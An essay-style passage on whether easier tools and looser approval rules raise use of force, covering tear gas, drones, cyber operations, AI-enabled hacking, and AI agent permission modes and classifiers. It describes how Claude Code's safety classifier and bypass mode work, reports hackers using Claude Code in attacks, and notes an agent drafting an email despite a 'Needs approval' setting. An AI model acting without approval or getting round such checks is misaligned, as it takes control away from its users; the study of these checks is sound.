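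The backlash came in March 1965, when the press reported that gas was in use. *Gas ‘Saving Lives Of Civilians’*, a newspaper report from the time, gives the official defence. A military spokesman said South Vietnamese troops had used tear gas only selectively, where guerrillas had mixed with civilians and artillery would probably have killed both. He was claiming that gas only replaced deadlier weapons, which was reasonable if troops would go on using it that way.

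In *Operation Stomp*, Ellison identifies a marine operation in September 1965 as the one that led to widespread use of tear gas in Vietnam. Another operation in October caused no public outcry, and in November the Pentagon allowed commanders to use tear gas in military operations generally. Officials in Washington continued to say that troops routinely used it to spare civilians, but in spring 1968 field commanders told headquarters that troops did not routinely use it that way.

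According to Schrader, American forces used tear gas in combat mainly to keep people out of an area or to force them out of tunnels, bunkers and undergrowth. They often then killed the people they had forced out with airstrikes, artillery or gunfire. *Chemical Warfare during the Vietnam War* traces the same change in the gas's role, from a humane alternative to a way of making ordinary weapons deadlier. The gas solved one of the army's hardest problems, finding the enemy. In the terms of the earlier worked example, it made the harsh option easier to carry out.

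Army purchases of CS tear gas for Southeast Asia rose from 367,000 pounds in fiscal 1964 to 1.6 million in 1966 and 6.1 million in 1969, and totaled 13.7 million pounds over the six years. Some of the increase reflects a bigger war. But most of the American troops had arrived by the end of 1967, and annual purchases rose fivefold between fiscal 1967 and fiscal 1969.

The case shows that a mild weapon can work together with a lethal one, but not how many more people died as a result. Without gas, soldiers who found an occupied bunker might have thrown in explosives and killed everyone inside. Gas gave the occupants a chance to come out and surrender, so it would have saved lives in that situation. But soldiers who only suspected that someone was hiding nearby might have moved on if they had no gas, so there it would have led to more deaths. Purchase figures don't show which situation was more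 common.

Officials could easily expand the use of tear gas because they didn't classify it as a chemical weapon. Lindberg explains that the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against gas warfare, and believed it was still following its own policy of never using chemical weapons first. Cohen's proposals had failed two years before the JASON study. His weapons would have had only conventional effects, but the taboo covered them because they were nuclear. In both cases, a weapon's category seems to have mattered more than the harm it did.

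The rules are now stricter. In 1975 President Ford signed an order renouncing the first use of riot-control agents in war, except in defensive situations where they could save lives. The exceptions include rescue missions, riots by prisoners of war, attacks in which the enemy hides behind civilians, and protecting convoys away from the front. Even then, the president must approve their use in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows tear gas for law enforcement but forbids it "as a method of warfare".

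The American exceptions closely match how officials described their use of gas in 1965. They mostly allow gas where the alternative is probably gunfire, and the general ban still covers using it to drive people out of hiding so they can be shot. Such a rule could allow gas as a substitute for gunfire while preventing its other uses. But the rule came after the war, and during the war the original justification did not limit the use of gas for long.

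### Who bought armed drones and who used them

Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, name the first three users of armed drones as the United States in 2001, Israel in 2004 and Britain in 2008. Fifteen more countries had armed drones by 2016, and more than half of those carried out strikes.

Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 54 states that now have larger, reusable armed drones ("MALE" stands for medium-altitude, long-endurance). It leaves out one-way drones, which may help explain why other counts are more than twice as high. Turkey has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021. Judging by the entries, about 20 of the 54 states have clearly carried out strikes and another six are suspected of doing so. The other 28 have no reported strikes.

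Drone use has spread quickly. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, cite figures showing that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, while the number of armed groups launching drone attacks rose from six to 91. American strikes caused the vast majority of drone deaths between 2009 and 2018, but only 16 percent in 2021.

Several states used their drones almost as soon as they could.

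| State | Armed drones available | First known strike | Existing conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | October 2007 | May 2008 | Afghanistan |
| Turkey | March 2016 | By September 2016 | Kurdish PKK militants |
| France | December 2019 | Two days after the first test launch | Militants in Mali |
| Azerbaijan | Ordered June 2020 | Autumn 2020 | Armenia, over Nagorno-Karabakh |
| Ukraine | April 2021 | October 2021 | Russian-backed separatists |

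Countries that own drones but have no such conflict have mostly not used them for strikes. Drone Wars suggests that Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige, and the Maldives uses its drones to patrol the sea. China has a large fleet and exports drones widely, but there is no sign that it has carried out a drone strike in a conflict.

Whether a drone strike would have happened without drones depends heavily on what other weapons the user has. France could already bomb militants from crewed jets. Djibouti, which struck insurgents near its border with Ethiopia in 2025, has far fewer alternatives, and so do most rebel groups. A military helicopter costs millions of dollars, while rebels can buy and arm a commercial drone for a few thousand or less. Schwartz and colleagues expect rebels' access to cheap armed drones to make civil wars easier to start and harder to end,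 and to increase foreign interference. They report that in Sudan, Iran and Egypt have supplied drones to the army, and the United Arab Emirates has supplied them to the army's opponents.

Their examples are plausible but don't test the theory. In eastern Congo, the M23 rebels fought without air support in 2012 and 2013 and failed. In their latest offensive, they had support from Rwandan drone strikes and took the region's two largest cities. But in 2012 UN investigators had already accused Rwanda of backing M23, so drones may have made Rwanda's intervention more effective without being the reason for it.

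Recent strikes also cast doubt on how well drones spare civilians. A Nigerian drone strike in December 2023 killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival. In April 2026 another hit what the air force called a "terrorist enclave", and local and human rights organisations say at least 100 civilians died. A drone can hit its target precisely and still kill the wrong people if the intelligence is bad. The comparisons that make drones seem less harmful to civilians come mostly from the American campaign in Pakistan, and other countries' strikes may not have the same results.

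Drones can also become less usable. Ukraine relied on its Turkish Bayraktar drones in the first months after Russia's invasion in 2022 but used them less over the summer. Observers have confirmed that at least eight crashed or were shot down. Ukraine came to use smaller, cheaper drones for much of the work.

### When presidents changed the approval rules

American approval rules provide a different kind of evidence, because they have changed several times while the drones stayed much the same. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, counted 128 American drone strikes in Pakistan in 2010, 75 in 2011, 50 in 2012 and 27 in 2013. In May 2013 President Obama tightened the rules for strikes outside active war zones. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and strikes required "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt, the standard Dunlap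 criticised. In 2016 there were three strikes in Pakistan. But strikes fell by about 60 percent between 2010 and 2012, before the new rules existed, so something else must explain much of the decline.

In 2017 President Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from Obama's rules, then replaced the rules with looser ones that gave commanders more freedom to act without White House approval. The military reported more than 120 strikes in Yemen that year, at least twice as many as the year before. In Somalia its count rose from about 14 in 2016 to 63 in 2019. These totals include strikes by crewed aircraft, so they don't show how much drone use alone increased.

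President Biden required White House approval again when he took office in January 2021, and the United States carried out no strikes in Somalia for the next six months. This pause is the best evidence that approval rules matter. However, Trump had just withdrawn most American troops from Somalia, so there were fewer to protect with air strikes. Trump loosened the rules again in early 2025, and the United States carried out over 100 strikes in Somalia that year, more than in any earlier year.

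Strikes have therefore tended to rise when approval became easier and fall when it became harder. But presidents choose the rules, and a president who wants more strikes has a reason to loosen them. Some of the increase in 2017 would probably have happened under the old rules.

### Buying what one already means to use

The same problem affects the whole record of drone purchases. States tend to buy weapons they expect to need, so a rise in strikes after a purchase doesn't show that the purchase caused it.

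Raw figures can suggest that drones make states more likely to carry out air strikes even when drones have no effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 states are fighting insurgents and bomb them with whatever aircraft they have, while the other 80 are at peace and bomb nobody. Fifteen states from each group buy drones, and the drones change nobody's behaviour. Half of the 30 owners now carry out air strikes, compared with 5 of the 70 states without drones, or 7 percent, so owners are about seven times as likely to carry them out.

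Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*, studied which states sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Security threats such as terrorism were one cause, as the invented example assumes. The type of government made no significant difference up to 2010, but after that non-democracies became more likely to seek and get armed drones. This creates another difficulty, because a government that answers to fewer people may be more willing to use force with or without drones.

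*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism or Are They Counterproductive* examines whether armed drone programmes reduce terrorism, using the eighteen countries that had them instead of only the American campaign in Pakistan. A similar measurement problem arises here, because if governments buy drones when attacks are at their worst, attacks may fall afterwards even if the drones have no effect.

Delays in delivery could help researchers separate the effect of having drones from the effect of wanting them, because a state that is waiting for drones wants them as much as one that has them. They could compare states that received their drones on time with states that had to wait for reasons unrelated to any war. Angola ordered Turkish drones in 2023 and then ran into financial trouble. Italy received American approval to buy weapons for its drones in 2015, but budget problems and political opposition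 kept them out of service until 2023. There may be too few cases for this comparison, though, since many of the states still waiting are at peace.

Such a comparison would also have to count every air strike, including those by crewed aircraft. France would be a good first case because its jets were already bombing militants in the Sahel when it armed its drones in December 2019. Its records should show whether total strikes rose or drone strikes only replaced some of the jets' strikes.

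## Offensive cyber operations: experiments, recorded incidents and approval rules

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and the United States answered with a cyber operation instead of air strikes or cruise missiles. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), the political scientists Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano treat this as an "offramp", a way for a state to hit back without using military force. If they are right, cyber operations often replace military force. But a state may also hack a rival it would otherwise have left alone, and breaking into a rival's networks in advance could start a conflict that neither side wanted.

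### Why some cyber operations are easy and others are not

Cyber operations seldom kill anyone or destroy anything physical. Booth and Reddie observe in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026) that this can make the consequences of launching or tolerating an attack seem less serious. The attacker can deny involvement, and the victim may take a long time to work out who was responsible. Some effects are reversible. A website flooded with traffic comes back when the traffic stops, though erased data may be lost permanently.

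The attacker may also face a milder response. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack than after other attacks, even when they considered the attacks equally serious.

Powerful operations are much harder to carry out. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, a study of how hacking might affect a crisis between the United States and China, explains that the attacker usually has to get inside the target's network and learn how it works. Stuxnet, the attack that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, took months if not years of reconnaissance, and its code would not have worked on North Korea's centrifuges. Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of the Sands casino company and the oil company Saudi Aramco before attacking them. Iran needed no such preparation to flood American banks'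 websites with traffic in 2012, but that attack did little damage.

An intruder who uses access to a system for an attack often loses that access. Once the victim notices the attack, it can shut the intruder out, which also ends any spying through the same access. Other possible targets may then repair the flaw that let the intruder in.

The most harmful cyber operations are therefore usually the least usable, which helps limit the damage. Faster or cheaper preparation weakens that limit. Preparation also determines what leaders can do in a crisis, because they can't order a serious attack on a network that nobody has already broken into.

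### Wargames with and without cyber options

Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024), in *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures*, tested the offramp idea with wargames about a military dispute between two equally powerful rivals. They randomly varied whether the crisis involved a cyberattack and whether players could respond with their own cyber operations. They report that cyber options reduced escalation because players used them as substitutes. Players without them took more conventional, escalatory actions, whether or not the crisis involved a cyberattack.

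Jensen and Valeriano have published detailed figures from a 400-person experiment with the same design. The participants included 213 students, 100 members of the military and 40 government officials. Each advised one of two nuclear-armed states and chose three responses from a list of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. Half of the participants could also choose cyber options, which the researchers had matched to the conventional ones by how escalatory they were. The table gives the number of people in each group of 100.

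| | Rival used cyber; cyber options | Rival used cyber; no cyber options | No sign of rival cyber; cyber options | No sign of rival cyber; no cyber options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wanted to de-escalate | 41 | 44 | 57 | 28 |
| Chose an escalatory response | 35 | 50 | 21 | 48 |
| Escalated using cyber | 6 | – | 11 | – |

Overall, 28 percent of the people with cyber options escalated, compared with 49 percent of those without. A longer list of responses can't easily explain this difference, because everyone chose exactly three responses and someone choosing at random would have escalated about as often from either list. List length might explain the result of the survey on low-yield nuclear weapons.

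The question in the top row, though, was meant to measure people's initial preference, before they went through the list of responses. If they answered it then, the cyber options can't have caused the gap between 57 and 28. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so either people had already seen the options or the two groups differed from the start.

The comparison is cleaner between the groups whose rival had used cyber operations, because they began with nearly the same preferences. In those groups, 35 people escalated when they had cyber options and 50 did when they had none. The difference is statistically significant, but the true reduction could be from about 1 to 29 percentage points. On the simplest reading, if the 50 had been given cyber options, six would have escalated by cyber means instead and 15 would have chosen something milder.

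This supports the offramp idea, but with limits. The figures count cyber operations only when they were part of an escalatory response, so they don't show how many people chose a mild cyber operation when they would otherwise have sent a diplomatic protest. The rival also never responded. The researchers rated stealing and misusing soldiers' personal data as equivalent to a public show of force by ships and aircraft, and a real government might disagree.

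The related surveys suggest that having cyber options made little difference to how far people wanted to escalate. Around the end of 2018, the polling company YouGov put a similar crisis to 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel. Jensen and Valeriano reported in The Washington Post that, among those with cyber options, 764 favoured de-escalation, 620 a proportional response and 156 escalation. They concluded that cyber options can help de-escalate military disputes, but they also reported similar levels among people who had no cyber options.

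The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation that advises the Pentagon, called such claims "extrapolations rather than direct findings", because the studies weren't designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. The criticism is fair for the survey but less so for the wargame, which found a difference between groups. Even in the wargame, though, the researchers measured what one side chose, not how the crisis ended.

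The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an earlier survey of 800 people in which about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent wanted to go further. This suggests that most people don't choose aggressive options in a crisis, but not that cyber options are the reason.

### When officials played

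American officials seemed reluctant to launch cyberattacks in war games. In *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons*, Schneider reviewed six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had done damage. Players repeatedly said that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war", and they were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch one.

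A cyber operation can't serve as a milder substitute for an air strike if decision-makers think it is more dangerous. Jensen and Valeriano's experiment offered specific cyber actions matched to conventional ones, while players in Schneider's games had to imagine the consequences for themselves. Newer officials may also be less nervous, since those games took place when the military was still building its cyber forces.

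The same American players did not retaliate for the large cyberattacks that their opponents launched in all six games, even though some had effects on allied countries comparable to those of nuclear weapons. The organisers had told players who was responsible, so doubts about the attacker's identity can't explain this restraint. One player said that cyber was "different psychologically". Schneider suggests that a virtual threat may not provoke the gut reaction that a physical attack does, or that a country as powerful as the United States may feel it can absorb the damage.

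In the remaining game, the leader of the American team used cyberattacks early against domestic and military targets, then launched a large conventional offensive. The cyber operations opened the way for heavier weapons, much as tear gas did in Vietnam. Schneider attributes the decision largely to the leader's willingness to take risks. Six games are too few to show how common such leaders are, but this one shows that the general reluctance depended on who was in charge.

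Booth and Reddie used a different game, Tantalus, to study whether threats can prevent cyberattacks. Players first choose an action, then receive any threats from the others, and can change their minds before acting. This lets researchers see when a threat stopped a planned action, which they can almost never see in real events. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack. Threats of cyber retaliation were less effective than nuclear threats.

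Players seldom tried to deter cyber operations, apparently because they thought them inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that states are neglecting a tool that works. That may be right, but players chose when to make threats. If they did so only when they expected to succeed, threats might work less well against the cyber operations they didn't try to deter.

### Recorded incidents from 2000 to 2016

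In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen analysed 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Most involved spying or limited disruption, such as taking websites offline. About 15 percent were attempts to damage or destroy part of the target's networks or operations.

In about a third of cases (89), the victim state responded with its own cyber operation within a year. These responses were rarely more severe than the original operation, and 54 were minor. The United States carried out 25 of the other 35, in response to repeated Russian and Chinese hacking.

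The one-third figure could be too high or too low. Rivals that constantly hack each other will sometimes appear to retaliate when they were going to attack anyway, which inflates the figure. But it leaves out responses such as sanctions and criminal charges. The figure covers only operations that became public, and the rate for all operations is probably lower because victims can't respond to intrusions they never discover.

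The low rate of retaliation doesn't show that cyber operations replaced anything worse. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, attackers flooded the websites of Turkish banks and government bodies, but Russia fired no missiles at Turkish bases. Valeriano and Jensen's Atlantic Council paper offers this as an example of substitution and describes it as a response without military force. But Lin-Greenberg recounts that Russia also retaliated by bombing in Syria, so the cyber operations may have replaced an attack on Turkey itself, but not all use of force.

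Only 11 of the 272 operations produced even a temporary political concession, and in all 11 the attacker also used other means, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. Valeriano and Jensen use this to argue that going on the offensive achieves little. But concessions are a poor measure of some operations. A government that shuts down a criminal group's servers wants to stop the thefts and isn't asking the group for anything.

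### How preparation could provoke an attack

A state can develop a missile or warhead on its own territory, but it has to prepare much of a cyberattack inside its opponent's networks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* argues that this creates a risk before anyone has decided to attack. An intruder gathering intelligence looks much like one preparing to shut the network down, and can switch from one to the other without giving any sign. The 2015 attack that blacked out parts of Ukraine, the first of two, may have begun as spying.

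The danger would be greatest in a crisis. Suppose two countries' military aircraft collide, and each government searches its networks more carefully. One government finds that the other has been inside its military command system for a year. It can't tell whether the intruder is only spying or is about to attack, and waiting could mean losing the system. If it strikes first, the existence of the cyber option will have caused the use of force it was supposed to prevent.

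The intruder has little chance of reassuring the victim, because explaining the intrusion would reveal its methods and the victim might not believe the explanation. Russia would have similar trouble telling a small Trident warhead from a large one, but a Trident missile is ambiguous only after launch, while a hidden intrusion may stay ambiguous for years.

Nobody has observed this sequence. Studies of past incidents, surveys and simulations find little connection between cyberattacks and escalation, and no military crisis between the United States and China has tested the argument since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. The study concludes only that the risk "cannot be dismissed". It finds that American policy recognises the danger of confusing spying with preparation for an attack. Chinese writers recognise that the two are hard to tell apart but don't discuss how that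 could lead to escalation.

States sometimes disclose their preparations on purpose. To deter Russian interference, the United States revealed in June 2019 that it had placed malware in Russia's power grid, according to the Atlantic Council paper. Disclosure may make a threat more believable, but the victim also learns where to look for the malware.

A Taser can stay in a holster, or a warhead in a submarine, without anyone intruding on the opponent, but keeping a cyberattack ready usually requires a continuing intrusion into the opponent's systems. Counting only the cyberattacks that states launch therefore misses the harm from intrusions that keep attacks ready.

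### American approval rules since 2012

In 2017 an adviser proposed cyber operations as one way to pressure rival states. President Trump reportedly answered, "you and your cyber … are going to get me in a war." A year later he made such operations much easier to approve.

The earlier rules came from Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama issued secretly in October 2012. The directive allowed offensive operations only after several agencies had reviewed them. Officials had to consider whether a conventional operation would suit the target better and whether an attack would expose other spying operations. They also had to keep the effects non-lethal and limited.

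In August 2018 Trump replaced this system with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum let the Defense Department and Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, start operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The Biden administration later began reviewing it. WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022) reports that in May 2022 Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, urged Biden to keep the memorandum unchanged. He argued that commanders needed speed and that their operations were an essential deterrent.

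The second Trump administration has gone further. Its cyber strategy of March 2026 proposed to "unleash the private sector", as Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026) recount in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*. In May, the administration included offensive cyber operations in its counterterrorism strategy. On August 12, Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies, under government control, spy on, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Trump memo lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations abroad* (2026) notes that the companies get no blanket authority.

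It is hard to tell whether the 2018 change led to more operations, because the government doesn't publish a count of them and Valeriano and Jensen's data end two years before the change. With a count, the change would probably be a good test of whether easier approval leads to more use, since it cut the effort of approval while the technology stayed much the same. Parts of the rules are also secret, as the August 2026 memorandum has a classified annex, according to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026).

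Publicly acknowledged operations are a poor measure of how many take place. Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026) reports that officials have recently acknowledged cyber operations tied to military activity. The government may be carrying out more of them, or it may have become more willing to talk about them, perhaps to deter foreign hackers.

Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because commanders already wanted to do more when the new memorandum gave them permission. In April 2018, four months before the memorandum, Cyber Command had published a strategy of "persistent action" that called for constant operations against rivals. The change in the rules for drone strikes also coincided with a wish to use the weapon.

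The most informative records would be those of proposals that officials rejected or abandoned under the 2012 directive. If commanders launched similar operations after August 2018, those were probably additional uses. If the number of operations stayed about the same but they happened sooner, the old system had mostly caused delay.

### What delegation adds

The experiments and the Iran case provide little evidence about delegation, because the people deciding had alternatives to a cyber operation. A president can order a cyber operation instead of an air strike, but a cyber commander can't order an air strike in peacetime, so an operation that the commander starts will rarely replace one. Trump personally approved the June 2019 cyber operation against Iran, so the clearest American example of substitution came from a president comparing the options and didn't depend on giving commanders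 more freedom.

Suppose the White House would approve ten cyber operations a year, six of them in place of air strikes. Once commanders can approve operations themselves, they launch another 40, none of which replaces an air strike. Now 12 percent of the 50 operations replace an air strike. If each operation does a twentieth as much harm as an air strike, all 50 together still do less harm than the six air strikes they replace. But that reduction comes entirely from the first ten, and the other 40 are worth having only if they prevent more harm than they cause.

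In a war, delegating approval for cyber operations could encourage commanders to use them in place of bombs. A commander who is already allowed to bomb an enemy radio station could disable it by cyber means instead, but might bomb it if approval for the cyber operation were slow. Cyber Command's 2018 strategy, however, was mainly about constant competition below the level of armed conflict, where the alternative to a cyber operation is often to do nothing.

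Supporters could accept that most delegated operations would not otherwise have happened and still favour them. An operation that disables an attacker's servers may protect thousands of people, and the chance may be gone by the time several agencies agree. Gallagher's other argument, deterrence, has weaker support. In the incidents from 2000 to 2016, cyberattacks did little to deter further attacks, and in Tantalus, threats of cyber retaliation were less effective than nuclear threats.

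Past restraint is also limited evidence that looser rules would be safe, because many of the recorded operations took place while American officials were vetting each proposal, partly to avoid escalation. Valeriano and Jensen think cyber operations can calm a crisis, but they opposed the 2018 change because they feared that rivals would misread a more aggressive policy.

The 2026 programme for private companies reduces different obstacles. Companies supply skill and labour, and the programme encourages them to gather information and propose operations, while the government keeps the final decision. Many of these operations will probably add to arrests rather than replace them, because the police often can't arrest criminals in countries that won't cooperate. The extra operations could be beneficial, since Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to online crime in 2025, according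 to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

Criminals often work through other people's computers, so an operation could mistakenly damage a hospital or business that had nothing to do with the crime. A company that earned money from each operation would also have a reason to propose more of them. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, thinks much will depend on how the government runs the programme and how much risk companies will accept.

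### AI systems that lower the cost of an attack

AI reduces the skill and time that cyber operations require, regardless of who approves them. In *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), Anthropic reported that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wrote that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit such flaws had "all dropped dramatically".

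Ease of use matters most for attacks that have so far been rare because they take so much preparation. An AI system that speeds up the study of an unfamiliar network could make a destructive attack nearly as convenient as flooding a website with traffic. But defenders can use the same system to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so it could raise or lower the number of successful attacks.

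Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and instead gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. OpenAI chose to give more people access but check who they were. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme unlocks more powerful abilities as users pass stricter checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

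In early June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed that the order created no mandatory licensing. But within two weeks the administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. On June 26 the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

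OpenAI said this kind of government control shouldn't become the long-term default. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that by September, companies were competing to join the government's list of trusted partners without knowing how the government chose them. Unclear criteria make approval take more effort for everyone, including the defenders the programme is supposed to help.

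In August, Anthropic began offering an option between no access and direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers can have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't give it other instructions. This restriction removes many harmful uses while keeping a valuable defensive one.

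In October the company introduced three levels of direct access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Level | Main work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks and checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
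| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. At every level it forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline. It also requires users to let it keep data for monitoring, with some exceptions.

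These levels require the most effort from users where misuse could do the most harm. That is better than making every use equally difficult, which would discourage ordinary defensive work along with attacks. But honest users still have to make the extra effort, and reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

The checks also apply mainly to people and organisations, not to each action. Once Anthropic has approved a team, the team can do a great deal before anyone looks at its work again. In this respect, tiered access is more like the 2018 delegation to military commanders than a permission prompt.

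### Who would have attacked anyway

An attacker who uses a newly available model may have been able to do the same thing with another model or by hand. In that case, wider access changes the attacker's tool but not the number of attacks. If the person previously lacked the skill to attack at all, wider access has added an attacker. Much of the argument over the June restrictions stems from this distinction.

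Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks that weren't already present in other public models, including Chinese ones (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). If his criticism is right, blocking Fable 5 took a useful tool away from defenders and prevented few attacks, because attackers could switch to another model.

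His argument doesn't automatically apply to Mythos 5, since Anthropic had designed Fable 5 as the safer version. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it said that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such abilities generally. The right policy may also change within months, because Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, and once they do, restricting any single model will prevent fewer attacks.

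In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to carry out most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. State hackers could already carry out such attacks, so AI probably replaced human labour in some of these cases. Others may have happened only because the saved labour let the hackers attack more organisations. A count of incidents involving AI doesn't show how many would have happened without it.

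Wider access can also help defenders repair software, which leaves attackers with fewer targets they can get into. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 10 percent succeed, for 100 successful attacks. If wider access raises the number of attempts to 1,500, the number of successful attacks falls only if defenders repair enough software to cut the success rate by more than a third, to below about 6.7 percent.

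If defenders get a model several months before attackers have anything similar, they can therefore make many repairs before attempts increase. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the restricted release in April. But finding a flaw doesn't repair it, and many organisations install repairs slowly. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it shows them the flaw in systems that haven't yet installed it.

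A company that keeps records of its model's use could measure some of this by comparing what a team did before and after approval, and by checking whether the flaws the team found were fixed. It would learn much less about the people it turned away, because its records wouldn't cover what they did after switching to another company's model or to one they run themselves.

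## Permissions for AI agents: usage data and a test of human approval

Anthropic's tiers of cyber access depend mostly on who is using a model, whereas permission prompts let a person approve or reject what an agent is about to do. A programmer may have to answer dozens of these prompts in a day. The person decides what the agent may do, and the agent chooses among the permitted actions. Looser permissions can therefore lead to more harm either because people allow more or because agents make fuller use of what people allow.

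### From approving every action to approving none

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug. In manual mode, the agent can read her project freely but asks before most other actions. If she tires of approving the same test command, she can write a standing rule that lets the agent run it without asking. Other rules force a prompt or forbid an action, and Anthropic says the rules that forbid actions apply in every mode.

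The broader a standing rule is, the more an agent can do without asking for approval. A rule for one test command saves time at little risk, but one that covers every Python program gives the agent almost complete access, since such a program can do nearly anything on the computer that its user can.

In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier does most of the reviewing. The agent can usually edit files in the project folder without review, because version control keeps earlier copies of the code and lets the user undo changes. The classifier reviews most other actions and blocks mass deletions, changes to live systems and transfers of sensitive data to outsiders, among other things. The user can override some of these blocks, but not all, by asking for the exact action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the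 agent's commands but not the agent's reasons for them, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

Bypass mode skips nearly all of these checks. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access, where the agent can't damage the user's computer. Another mode, meant for unattended work, blocks every action that would otherwise need the user's approval.

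According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's programming agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off area that usually contains only the current project and has no network connection. Codex must request approval before going outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends those requests to a second agent without changing the sandbox. OpenAI says that sessions with this option stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the second agent approves around 99 percent of the requests it receives.

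Some products give users less control than they seem to. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The products tended to offer either constant prompts or automatic decisions that users could hardly see or influence. In the Claude chatbot, for example, a tool set to "Needs approval" created an email draft without asking. When ChatGPT used its own remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for it. A user of either product could easily think she was approving more than she was.

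### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. It infers that many people approve individual actions out of habit.

That may be right, but the two percentages don't establish it. Someone who read every request carefully would also approve 97 percent if nearly all of them were safe. And people can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

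Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. OpenAI found something similar in its internal traffic, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

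People also loosen their settings as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, gives a figure above 40 percent for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times. They may have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. But people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so part of the difference may come from who kept using it.

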